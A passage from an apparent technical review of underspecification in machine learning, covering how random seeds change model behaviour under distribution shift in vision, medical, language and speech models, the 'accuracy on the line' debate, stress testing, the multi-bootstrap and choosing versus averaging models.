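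Pretraining made the networks much more accurate under every corruption, but it did not remove the variation. The standard deviation fell to a third on pixelated pictures and more than doubled on pictures with changed contrast. All 30 BiT networks started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment leaves out any differences that would come from repeating the pretraining and probably understates the total variation.

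ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects at odd angles and in unusual places. The ResNet-50 networks had nearly the same accuracy on it, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but any two of them gave different answers for 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 16% on ImageNet. ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's classes, so a fairer comparison uses ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The networks disagreed on 24.5% of those, about half the ObjectNet rate.

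The networks disagree more on ObjectNet mostly because they are wrong more often. Dividing the disagreement by the error rate, as Fort and colleagues did for ensembles, gives 0.66 on the full ImageNet test and 0.69 on ObjectNet. The networks' mistakes therefore overlap about as much on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, but they are three times as common. Even so, changing the seed changes the answer for a given ObjectNet picture about half the time.

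Training many networks and keeping the most robust one may not yield a network that resists corruption equally well on new images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which is a proof that no change to an input below a given size can alter the network's answer. On handwritten digits, networks whose random seeds made them the most robust on one test set were also the most robust on a second, with a correlation of at least 0.966. On another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so much of the advantage of a good seed there depended on the particular test images.

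### Retina scans and skin conditions

The two medical imaging pipelines were research versions intended as precursors of medical products. One detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds and compared them, using the same kind of score as in the X-ray study, on images from several types of camera, including one that had supplied no training images. The scores varied more on the unfamiliar camera than expected from the ordinary test.

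Ten models are too few to estimate variation precisely. If their scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. A moderate difference between two cameras can therefore result from the small number of runs. This is not a concern in the ImageNet experiment, which used 50 networks and found a more than twentyfold difference.

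The skin pipeline recognizes common conditions from photographs. Its ten models had stable overall accuracy, and the stress test compared them within groups of patients by skin type, on a scale based on skin tone and reaction to sunlight. Scores are noisier in smaller groups, so D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the models' scores varied more within each group than its size would explain. They did only for type IV, a moderately dark skin type (p = 0.03). If the seed had no special effect in that group, variation this large would occur by chance in about 3% of cases.

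This is weak evidence. Among four independent comparisons, at least one would reach p = 0.03 by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and Heller also note that laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated the skin types from old photographs, which may have introduced errors. Their summary, that the seed caused variation in the skin-type groups similar to that on the new camera, is therefore stronger than the statistics support. The result also does not show that the models are equally reliable for every skin type, because a comparison of ten models on small groups could easily miss a real difference.

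Variation between seeds also affects comparisons between medical models. If two copies of the same model, trained with different seeds, can differ by a statistically significant amount, then a significant difference between single copies of two designs doesn't establish that one design is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for variation between seeds to an earlier method of checking claims that one medical imaging model outperforms another. In its simulations, the extra term raises the evidence needed to support such claims.

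### Kidney injury and hospital routine

D'Amour and colleagues examined a pipeline that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. It uses the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The records contain physiological signals, such as the level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. They also contain operational signals, such as the time of a blood test and which other tests the doctor ordered with it.

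Operational signals can predict illness because staff act on what they see in patients. If routine samples are taken early in the morning, a sample from the middle of the night suggests that somebody was worried. A model can use that clue to predict correctly as long as the hospital keeps its routine, but the clue becomes misleading at a new hospital that draws its routine samples in the evening. Because operational and physiological signals overlap in the training data, models can rely on them to different degrees and still get similar scores.

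The researchers trained 15 models and altered the test records by shifting the times of day and reducing the laboratory orders to a basic panel of common blood tests. They then compared each model's decisions about the same patients before and after the changes. Some decisions flipped from "at risk" to "not at risk", and others flipped the opposite way. Two models that differed only in the seed had different numbers of flips, mostly at different points in different patients' records.

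A shifted clock doesn't change a patient's kidneys, so a flip caused by the time alone is an error of reasoning even when the new answer happens to be right. The laboratory change is harder to interpret. The missing tests may contain real medical information, and a good model could reasonably change its prediction without them. But the dependence on the seed is a sign of underspecification in both cases. (D'Amour and colleagues also tried removing the timestamps from the model's input.)

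### Gender and occupation in language models

For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a network pretrained to predict hidden words in a large collection of text. Both pretraining and fine-tuning involve chance. To separate their effects, the researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each resulting network 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. In the stress test, each model compared a sentence about an occupation, such as "A nurse is walking", with one about a woman and one about a man. The first sentence does not give the nurse's gender, so the two ratings should be equal. The researchers correlated the gap between the ratings with the share of women in each occupation, taken from US statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, so the share of women accounts for about 9%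 of the variation in the gap in the least affected model and 49% in the most affected.

The other task was working out whom a pronoun refers to. A model may be more likely to link "she" with a nurse than with an engineer, even when the sentence makes the right answer clear. The correlation between this bias and the occupational statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across seeds. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of systems, so changing the seed had about as much effect as changing the type of system.

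The correlation measures how closely the gaps follow the statistics, not how large they are, so a model with tiny gaps in exactly the expected order would have a correlation of 1 but do little harm. All the correlations were positive, which suggests that the problem is partly structural. Every model learned some link between gender and occupation from the training text, and the seed affected how closely it followed that link.

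Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT resembled each other more than models fine-tuned from different ones. Much of the difference between models was therefore present before fine-tuning. Few users pretrain a language model themselves. Most download one, so thousands of applications can inherit the results of a single pretraining run. Fine-tuning that model 20 times would reveal only part of the variation, because it would miss the differences across pretraining runs.

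### Misleading sentence pairs

D'Amour and colleagues used the same five pretrained networks for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 models' accuracies were all within about one percentage point of each other on the ordinary test but varied much more on several stress tests.

Many of these tests penalize models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't follow from "The lawyer was thanked by the judge", though the two sentences use almost the same words. In ordinary training data, sentences that share many words often do follow from one another, so a model can score well either by counting shared words or by working out who did what to whom. The ordinary test contains too few misleading pairs to lower the word-counting model's score much, but a test made up of such pairs separates the two kinds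 of model.

The results varied between pretrained networks and between fine-tunings of the same network, so an engineer who starts from the same pretrained network each time can still get models that behave quite differently. The models that did best on one stress test did not always do best on the others.

### Six seeds of a speech model

The 2020 networks are small by current standards. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) ran a similar experiment on Granite-Speech-2B, which transcribes speech using a language model of 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it six times on the same 460 hours of clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, changing only the seed.

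The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On held-out clean audiobook recordings, the six models' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, the error rates differed by up to 8.57 points. The model with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

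Common Voice is also harder, and harder tests tend to produce larger differences. To allow for this, Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate on each test. The result was 1.1% on clean audiobooks, 4.7% on more difficult audiobooks and 18.6% on Common Voice. They attribute part of the increase to difficulty and most of it to the change of data.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, every run started from the same weights, so the seed could change only the order of the recordings and which units dropout switched off. When the researchers retrained four of the models without dropout, 78% of the variation in their main measure remained. The order of the recordings is therefore the most likely cause, although the researchers did not rule out small differences in how the hardware adds numbers.

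Ginjala and colleagues mainly studied how evenly the system serves different people. For black speakers in Fair-Speech, a dataset with information about each speaker, the error rate differed by up to 4.68 points between seeds, while the usual 95% interval for a single model was 1.76 points wide. That interval estimates how much the result would vary with other recordings, but not how much it would vary if the model were retrained. More test data reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. When they enlarged a set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, the interval became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed.

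The researchers compared the seed's effect with that of a deliberate design choice, the amount of audio compression, which changed the number of audio units the language model receives per second by a factor of 2.7. Their main measure of unfairness is the gap between the error rates of the worst- and best-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. For example, group error rates of 16% and 10% with an overall rate of 12% give a value of 0.5. In a test of three seeds at three levels of compression, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in this measure and compression explained 8.3%.

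Compression explained more of the variation than the seed did on the same kind of measure for gender (87.5%) and age (90.8%). The seed's largest effect, on a different measure for accents, came almost entirely from differences in overall accuracy, but most of the variation in the ethnicity measure remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

The effect got weaker when Ginjala and colleagues added 500 hours of more varied audiobook recordings. The seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of training data, but in only 6 with 960 hours. Earlier, adding more recordings of the same kind had not helped, as the variation between seeds rose by 37% when clean speech increased from 100 to 460 hours. Going through the 460 hours three times instead of once also raised it. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, as expected if the clean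 recordings don't determine how a model should treat unfamiliar voices, but an experiment that varied the two separately was inconclusive.

A larger version with 8 billion parameters had the same pattern, with differences between runs of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. It had only three seeds, and three runs normally span a smaller range than six. Adjusting for that raises the Common Voice difference to about 4 points, still below the smaller model's 8.57, but three runs are too few to establish that a larger model reduces the variation.

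Ginjala and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that, with 460 hours of training data, two systems trained once each must differ by more than 0.30 on the ethnicity measure before the difference exceeds what the seed alone could cause. In the example with an overall error rate of 12%, that is a difference of 3.6 points in the gap between groups. They derived the threshold from six runs of one model family in English, and say that such figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude and that others should measure their own.

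### How language models grow apart during training

The experiments described so far compared finished models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) examined when during training the differences between models arise. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers had trained each size several times with different random seeds and saved copies along the way. They compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

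For two models that give the next token probabilities p and q, Fehlauer and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) ln (p(s) / q(s))

The sum runs over all tokens s, and the result is zero if the models agree completely. If only two tokens were possible, and one model gave them 90% and 10% while the other gave each 50%, the divergence would be 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The researchers averaged this over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They found four phases:

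1. Until about step 16, all models give nearly equal probability to every token, so they differ little.
2. From step 16 to 256, they learn how common each token is and become much more alike.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they begin to use the preceding words and quickly grow apart.
4. After that, they slowly become more alike again, the larger models faster than the smaller ones.

The models' average prediction error fell throughout training. In the third phase, they all got better at predicting the text while becoming less like each other, so the training loss did not show this divergence. The smallest models never really became similar again, and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

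Agreement also varied widely between words, which the average does not show. The models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. Frequent tokens dominate the average loss, so models can agree on most of the text and still disagree about unusual words, which often carry the specific content of a sentence.

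This fits the account of underspecification, in which models differ most where the training data constrain them least, but doesn't test it directly, because the text came from the same collection as the training data. Fehlauer and colleagues also found broadly the same four phases on a grammar test, and the last two in a set of BERT models whose earliest stages had not been saved. They warn that the size of the training steps was still increasing during the early phases, which may have affected the pattern.

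### Seeds in larger language models

If larger models converge faster, the choice of random seed might stop affecting results above some size. Results from models with over a billion parameters are mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three pretraining runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. Their average scores on a set of tasks were close (54.3, 54.0 and 54.5), but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points, enough to change whether the training method under study appeared to help or harm.

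*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found much more variation among eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting weights changed, but the models' ability to predict Wikipedia text stayed relatively stable. An average over many tasks can also hide such variation, because a run that does well by chance on one task may do badly on another.

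Much larger models can still vary between fine-tuning runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and differed only in their random seed. Accuracy varied more across the three resulting models than it did with any change the study made to the data or training recipe. The share of questions on which a model never produced the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. But all three models always reasoned in Greek, and the length of their reasoning hardly varied.

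## Whether ordinary test accuracy predicts performance under shift

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal held-out accuracy can behave differently on shifted data. Other researchers compared hundreds of networks whose held-out accuracy varied widely, and found that the more accurate ones nearly always did better on shifted data too. This is a serious objection to the 2020 study, because if the pattern holds in general, engineers can choose the model with the highest held-out accuracy, and differences between random seeds matter little.

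### Accuracy on the line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. They plotted accuracy on shifted photographs against accuracy on ordinary ones and fitted a line through the 78 models that had no special training for robustness. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ordinary test set, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames.

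They concluded that a training method deserves credit for robustness only if it lifts a model above the line. They call the height above it effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the line predicts

Suppose the line predicts 70% accuracy on shifted data for models with 80% held-out accuracy, and 80% for models with 90%. A model that scores 80% on held-out data and 75% on shifted data has an effective robustness of +5 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points, although it is more accurate on both tests. Few models scored far above the line on new datasets. Among the accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, but they gained only about 1 to 2 points, and another network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

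Google researchers reached a similar conclusion. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) compared 39 models on 23 measures of robustness. The measures ranked the models in much the same order, and most added little information beyond ImageNet accuracy. D'Amour and four others worked on both this paper and the underspecification study, so the group knew of the objection early.

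Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the broadest evidence in *Accuracy on the Line*, for which they trained more than 3,000 models, from random forests to vision transformers.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected pictures (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
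| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it.

The line is straight only after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1, another newly collected test set. Every model loses accuracy on this test set, by an amount that can be predicted from the line. A held-out accuracy of 60% corresponds to 50% on the new pictures, 90% to 81% and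 95% to 88%.

Miller and colleagues proved that such a line appears in a simple case. Two classes form round clouds of points, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. On the probit scale, the accuracies before and after the shift lie near a line with slope α/γ, and they get closer to it as the number of input dimensions grows. If the centres move 30% closer together and the spread stays the same, a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to about 82%.

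The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the models. Someone who knows the models can choose a direction that breaks the pattern, as D'Amour and colleagues did in their simplified network. The two theoretical results are compatible because the proof describes a typical shift, while D'Amour and colleagues describe a shift aimed at a particular model.

Some real shifts also break the pattern. In Camelyon17, models detect breast cancer in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone did not cause it. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 pictures also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the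 same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93, consistent with their theory.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An engineer who wants to know whether the line holds for a new hospital seems to need correct labels from that hospital, and with those labels could measure the accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues found a way to check with unlabelled data. They use agreement, the share of inputs to which two networks give the same answer:

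1. Measure the agreement of many pairs of networks on held-out data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
2. Put both figures on the probit scale and fit a line through the pairs.
3. If the pairs lie close to the line, assume that accuracy follows a line with the same slope and intercept.
4. Use that line to convert each network's held-out accuracy into an estimate for the shifted data.

Where agreement followed a line, the estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. For fog on CIFAR-10, the two fitted lines predict accuracies of 80% and 81% for a network with 90% held-out accuracy. The lines match less well on CIFAR-10.2, where they predict 76% and 80% for the same network. On Camelyon17 the fit was poor for both accuracy (R² of 0.26) and agreement (0.23), so the engineer could have seen from the agreement fit that the estimate might be unreliable. The method works only for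 neural networks, because other kinds of model often follow an accuracy line but their agreement follows a different one.

Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. An earlier theorem shows that networks trained from different seeds disagree, on average, as often as they are wrong, provided that their combined votes are calibrated for each class. But even on ordinary photographs, D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks disagreed much less often than they were wrong. Baek and colleagues' method doesn't need the two rates to be equal. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares ways of predicting accuracy under shift, found that agreement ranked results well even where class-by-class calibration had failed. The rank correlations between estimated and actual performance on two such datasets were 0.979 and 0.926.

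Agreement between networks is a poor guide to accuracy when they all make the same mistake. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), an ensemble learned a curve that depends only on distance from a centre, then predicted it at distances absent from the training data. The networks agreed closely but were far off because they all continued the curve in the same direction. A good linear fit can also mislead. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes spurious predictions of performance under shift from models trained on uncurated text data. It also points out that shifts often come with unbalanced classes, which accuracy can fail to reflect. If 90% of records belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class is 90% accurate.

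### How both findings can be true

The studies of lines compared models of very different quality, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models of nearly the same quality. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's accuracy on shifted data is its held-out accuracy minus 10 points, plus an individual deviation with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the held-out accuracies are spread evenly over a range of w points, their variance is w²/12, and

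R² = (w²/12) / (w²/12 + 1)

| Range of held-out accuracy | Variance due to held-out accuracy | Variance due to individual deviations | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 90% | 75 | 1 | 0.987 |
| 75% to 77% | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 75.9% to 76.0% | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.0008 |

The individual deviations are the same size in every row. They are barely visible over the wide range but account for almost all of the variation when the range is only a tenth of a point. This effect is called range restriction. Even the largest variation in the 2020 photograph experiments, a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated pictures, would leave an R² of 0.93 over the wide range. A nearly perfect line on a plot is therefore compatible with underspecification.

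The line is still useful for large differences. In the example, a model that leads by 10 points on the ordinary test is practically certain to do better on shifted data, while a model that leads by half a point does better only about 64% of the time. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) adds that any new score computed from clean data to predict behaviour under shift has to predict it better than clean accuracy does.

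D'Amour and colleagues' correlations fit this account. Among their 50 ResNet-50 networks, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.47. Among the 30 pretrained BiT networks it was 0.47, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71, so ordinary accuracy still predicted ObjectNet accuracy to some extent. In response to the results of Taori and Djolonga, D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, arbitrary differences between seeds may account for more of the improvement still possible on shifted data. Their two groups of networks don't show whether this is true, since pretraining reduced the variation on some shifts and raised it on others.

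### Are the differences between seeds only noise?

A second objection is that the differences between seeds could be luck, because a test set contains a limited number of pictures. If a network had the same chance p of being right on each of n pictures, its measured accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the ResNet-50 networks, this binomial estimate compares with the observed variation as follows. (Djolonga and colleagues give the size of ObjectNet as 18,574 pictures.)

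| Test pictures | Number | Average accuracy | Binomial estimate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelated | 50,000 | 19.7% | 0.18 points | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 50,000 | 10.0% | 0.13 points | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 50,000 | 60.7% | 0.22 points | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 25.9% | 0.32 points | 0.2 points |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 50,000 | 75.9% | 0.19 points | 0.1 points |

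Noise can't explain the result for pixelated pictures, where the observed variation is 13 times the estimate. On ObjectNet the observed variation is smaller than the estimate, but there may still be something to explain, because the binomial formula gives too high a figure when all the networks answer the same pictures. For example, if every network got the same easy half of a test right and the same hard half wrong, each would score exactly 50%. The formula would still predict some variation, even though there was none.

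D'Amour and colleagues therefore used a permutation test, which compares the observed variation with the variation expected if the errors were randomly distributed among the networks. On ObjectNet, chance alone would produce variation this large about 0.2% of the time for ResNet-50 and even less often for BiT. On ordinary ImageNet, the figures were 20% for ResNet-50 and 47% for BiT, so those differences could easily be noise.

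Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured the real differences with far more networks. If network errors on different pictures are independent, chance contributes a variance of (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), where εᵢ is the share of training runs that get picture i wrong. A picture that half the runs get wrong adds 0.25 to the sum, and one that 1% get wrong adds only 0.01. Jordan subtracts this from the observed variance:

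real variance = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

Jordan trained 1,000 networks with 18 layers on ImageNet. Their accuracy on the ordinary test had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of such pictures was only 0.034. The corresponding estimates were 0.071 for ImageNetV2, 0.179 for ObjectNet, 0.181 for a set of artworks and 0.257 for a set of sketches.

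A simpler experiment confirms that some random seeds score higher than others on an ordinary test mostly by chance. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

The noise objection therefore holds for the ordinary test but not for shifted data. This helps D'Amour and colleagues' case, because their networks were probably even closer in accuracy on the training distribution than their scores suggest. It also means that the weak correlations between ordinary and shifted accuracy add little evidence, because if the ranking on the ordinary test is mostly noise, it can't predict much.

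Jordan's figures also show that the real differences between runs can be small. On the natural shifts in this experiment, two runs would rarely differ by a full point, far less than D'Amour and colleagues found for strong corruptions. Seeds that did well on one shift did no better than other seeds on most of the other shifts. The only noticeable correlation was between artworks and sketches (an R² of 0.14), probably because both sets contain many sketches.

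Some training procedures give unstable results even without a shift. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The real standard deviation between runs on ordinary data was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, which is the size D'Amour and colleagues used. A large difference between two fine-tuned language models can therefore reflect a difference in performance on ordinary data, which a held-out test can detect.

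### When a better test score means worse results under shift

Accuracy on shifted data can also fall as held-out accuracy rises. Suppose the training photographs usually show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the shifted photographs usually show the reverse. A model that relies more on the background will then do better on held-out data and worse on shifted data. This is a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. On a plot of shifted accuracy against held-out accuracy, it can produce a downward-sloping line, whereas underspecification produces a vertical one.

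Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels can have the same effect when the data also contain many irrelevant features. A model can use those features to fit the wrong labels, which leads to errors when the features change. They prove a lower bound on this error for linear classifiers.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for an inverse relationship on Camelyon17 between held-out accuracy and accuracy at a new hospital. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and repeatedly retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the data. With more passes, held-out accuracy tended to rise slightly while accuracy at the new hospital fell. They also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty that made each rely on different features.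 These models covered a much wider range of accuracies and showed the inverse relationship clearly, although the two accuracies rose together among the less accurate models.

A large study by Wenzel and others had found no such trade-off on any dataset. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten pretrained networks together, the falling lines disappeared and a vertical one remained. This shows how a study could miss the effect, but also that the effect was small on Camelyon17 for models trained in the usual way, whose held-out accuracies hardly differed.

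The evidence is stronger on other data. Using only well-known training methods, Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. The trade-off was clear on two of them, one containing images of birds against land or water backgrounds and the other containing research papers to be classified by subject as the years pass. On both, held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift generally peaked at different points in training. Engineers commonly stop training when held-out accuracy peaks, so on these datasets they would generally have discarded the versions that were most accurate under shift.

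## Stress tests, added constraints and model selection

An ordinary test can't show which of many equally accurate models will behave well under other conditions, so engineers have to add information that the test lacks. D'Amour and Heller recommend starting with stress tests. Once engineers have quantified a requirement, they can try to meet it by choosing among models, averaging them, constraining their training, or handing doubtful cases to a person.

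### From a requirement to a test

A testable requirement specifies what changes, what should stay the same and how much deviation is acceptable. For example, "the kidney model should not depend on hospital routine" is too vague to test, but an engineer can check whether fewer than 1% of the model's decisions change when every timestamp is moved by six hours and the rest of the record is left alone. The engineer should then test several models retrained with different random seeds, because one model may pass by chance.

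At Google, Webster, Wang and colleagues built tests of this kind in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020). D'Amour and colleagues used one of them, a sentence-similarity test of gender and occupation, on BERT.

That test can find only the link its designers chose, so Webster and colleagues added a more open-ended test called DisCo. The model fills the blank in sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college", and a program counts how many of its top-ranked words appear significantly more often with names of one gender. DisCo identified art and music as gendered subjects, although nobody had listed them beforehand. When the researchers sorted the names into random groups, the count was almost zero.

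The four public models compared differed in accuracy by at most about two percentage points on any task. In the table, the pronoun and similarity columns give the correlation with occupational statistics, and the last column gives DisCo's average count for nouns such as "poetess". Lower is better throughout.

| Model | Pronouns | Similarity | DisCo, nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT Base | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
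| ALBERT Large | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.0 |
| BERT Base | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.8 |
| BERT Large | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.0 |

ALBERT Large did best on DisCo and worst on pronouns, while BERT Large did best on similarity and worst on DisCo. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation between tests, but D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between tests across models from a single pipeline, both for corrupted photographs and for misleading sentence pairs. Passing one stress test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass another, and a set of tests covers only the failures that somebody thought to include.

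The tests themselves can be faulty. Stanford University (2025) reported that researchers who examined thousands of AI benchmarks found as many as one in twenty invalid. At that rate, a set of ten would contain at least one invalid test about 40% of the time.

Medical researchers call testing on data from elsewhere "external validation", and D'Amour and Heller note that medical reporting guidelines have long included it. Such a test covers particular hospitals at a particular time and a particular trained model, so the engineer has to repeat it after retraining.

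### Claims about a model and claims about a method

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a hypothetical example to explain why researchers need more than one copy of a model, each trained from a different random seed. Suppose a public copy of BERT has a gender correlation of 0.35, and a correction lowers it to 0.25. A new BERT, trained with the correction from the start, has a correlation of 0.30. Applying the correction from the start may be less effective, or the difference may be due to the new model's random seed.

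The group, mostly at Google, pretrained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, and released all the copies. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, a cost that other researchers can now avoid. The release came with a statistical method, the multi-bootstrap, which estimates how much a result might change with other seeds and other test examples. To compare two training methods, it works as follows:

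1. From the n trained models, draw n at random with replacement, so that some occur twice and others not at all.
2. Draw a new set of test examples in the same way.
3. Compute each method's average score on these draws, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. The spread of the differences measures the uncertainty, and the share with the wrong sign is the p-value.

If the correction starts from existing models, each corrected model has the same seed as the model it came from. The program draws the two as a pair, which cancels out much of the variation between seeds. If the two methods train separate models, the program draws from each group independently.

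Sellam and colleagues tested a correction that randomly swaps "he" and "she" in the training text. They measured the gender correlation on a pronoun task covering 60 occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 uncorrected models. Further training on the altered text lowered the average from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), while accuracy hardly changed.

Training on the altered text from the beginning seemed to help more, averaging 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the further training. Whether this difference is statistically significant depends on what the bootstrap resamples.

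| Redrawn | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who resampled only the seeds would have reported a clear benefit, but that benefit might not hold for other occupations. The occupations contributed more uncertainty than the seeds did, so adding occupations would probably help more than adding training runs. The proof behind the method covers scores that are simple averages over examples, such as accuracy. It does not cover correlations, though Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for other kinds of score too.

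The multi-bootstrap supports claims about a training method's average result, but individual models still ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4 after the further training. A company that trains only one model could get one close to the uncorrected average, so it has to test the model it will use.

### Choosing one model or averaging several

An engineer who has a stress test can train many models and keep the one that does best on it, whereas a deep ensemble averages the models' predictions. D'Amour and colleagues argue that averaging is not necessarily better, because equally accurate models do not all meet a further requirement equally well. In the epidemic example, someone who knows how long patients stay infectious should use that number rather than average the forecasts for every possible duration.

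The same can happen with networks. Suppose four of five networks use the number of shared words to classify sentence pairs, while the fifth uses who did what to whom. On a misleading pair, the first four each give the right answer a probability of 0.3, and the fifth gives it 0.9. The average is (4 × 0.3 + 0.9)/5 = 0.42, so the ensemble gets the pair wrong on a yes-or-no question.

An appendix to the 2020 paper compares the two approaches on ImageNet. On pixelated pictures, averaging all 50 ResNet-50 networks never beat the best single network. The researchers appear to have picked that network using the same pictures, which favours it. This advantage is probably small at the strongest pixelation, where the networks differed far more than chance would explain.

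A more serious limitation is that the engineer must know in advance that the network will be given pixelated pictures, and must have labelled examples of them. The best network for pixelation may also do poorly on blur. If three stress tests are unrelated and a fifth of networks pass each one, only one network in 125 passes all three, and an engineer who trains 50 has about a 33% chance of finding one that does.

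Ensembles don't require anyone to predict the shift, and in the 2019 benchmark they gave the most reliable probabilities on most of the shifted data. But every member has to run on each input, instead of just one selected network. Selecting one network therefore makes most sense when there is a good test for a known requirement, and averaging when the shift is unknown. An engineer can also do both by averaging only the networks that pass the test.

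### Constraints and their cost

Instead of training many models and hoping that one meets the requirement, an engineer can build the requirement into training. Let R_C be the lowest risk (average loss on the training distribution) among the models that meet requirement C. The cost of the constraint is

cost = R_C − R_min

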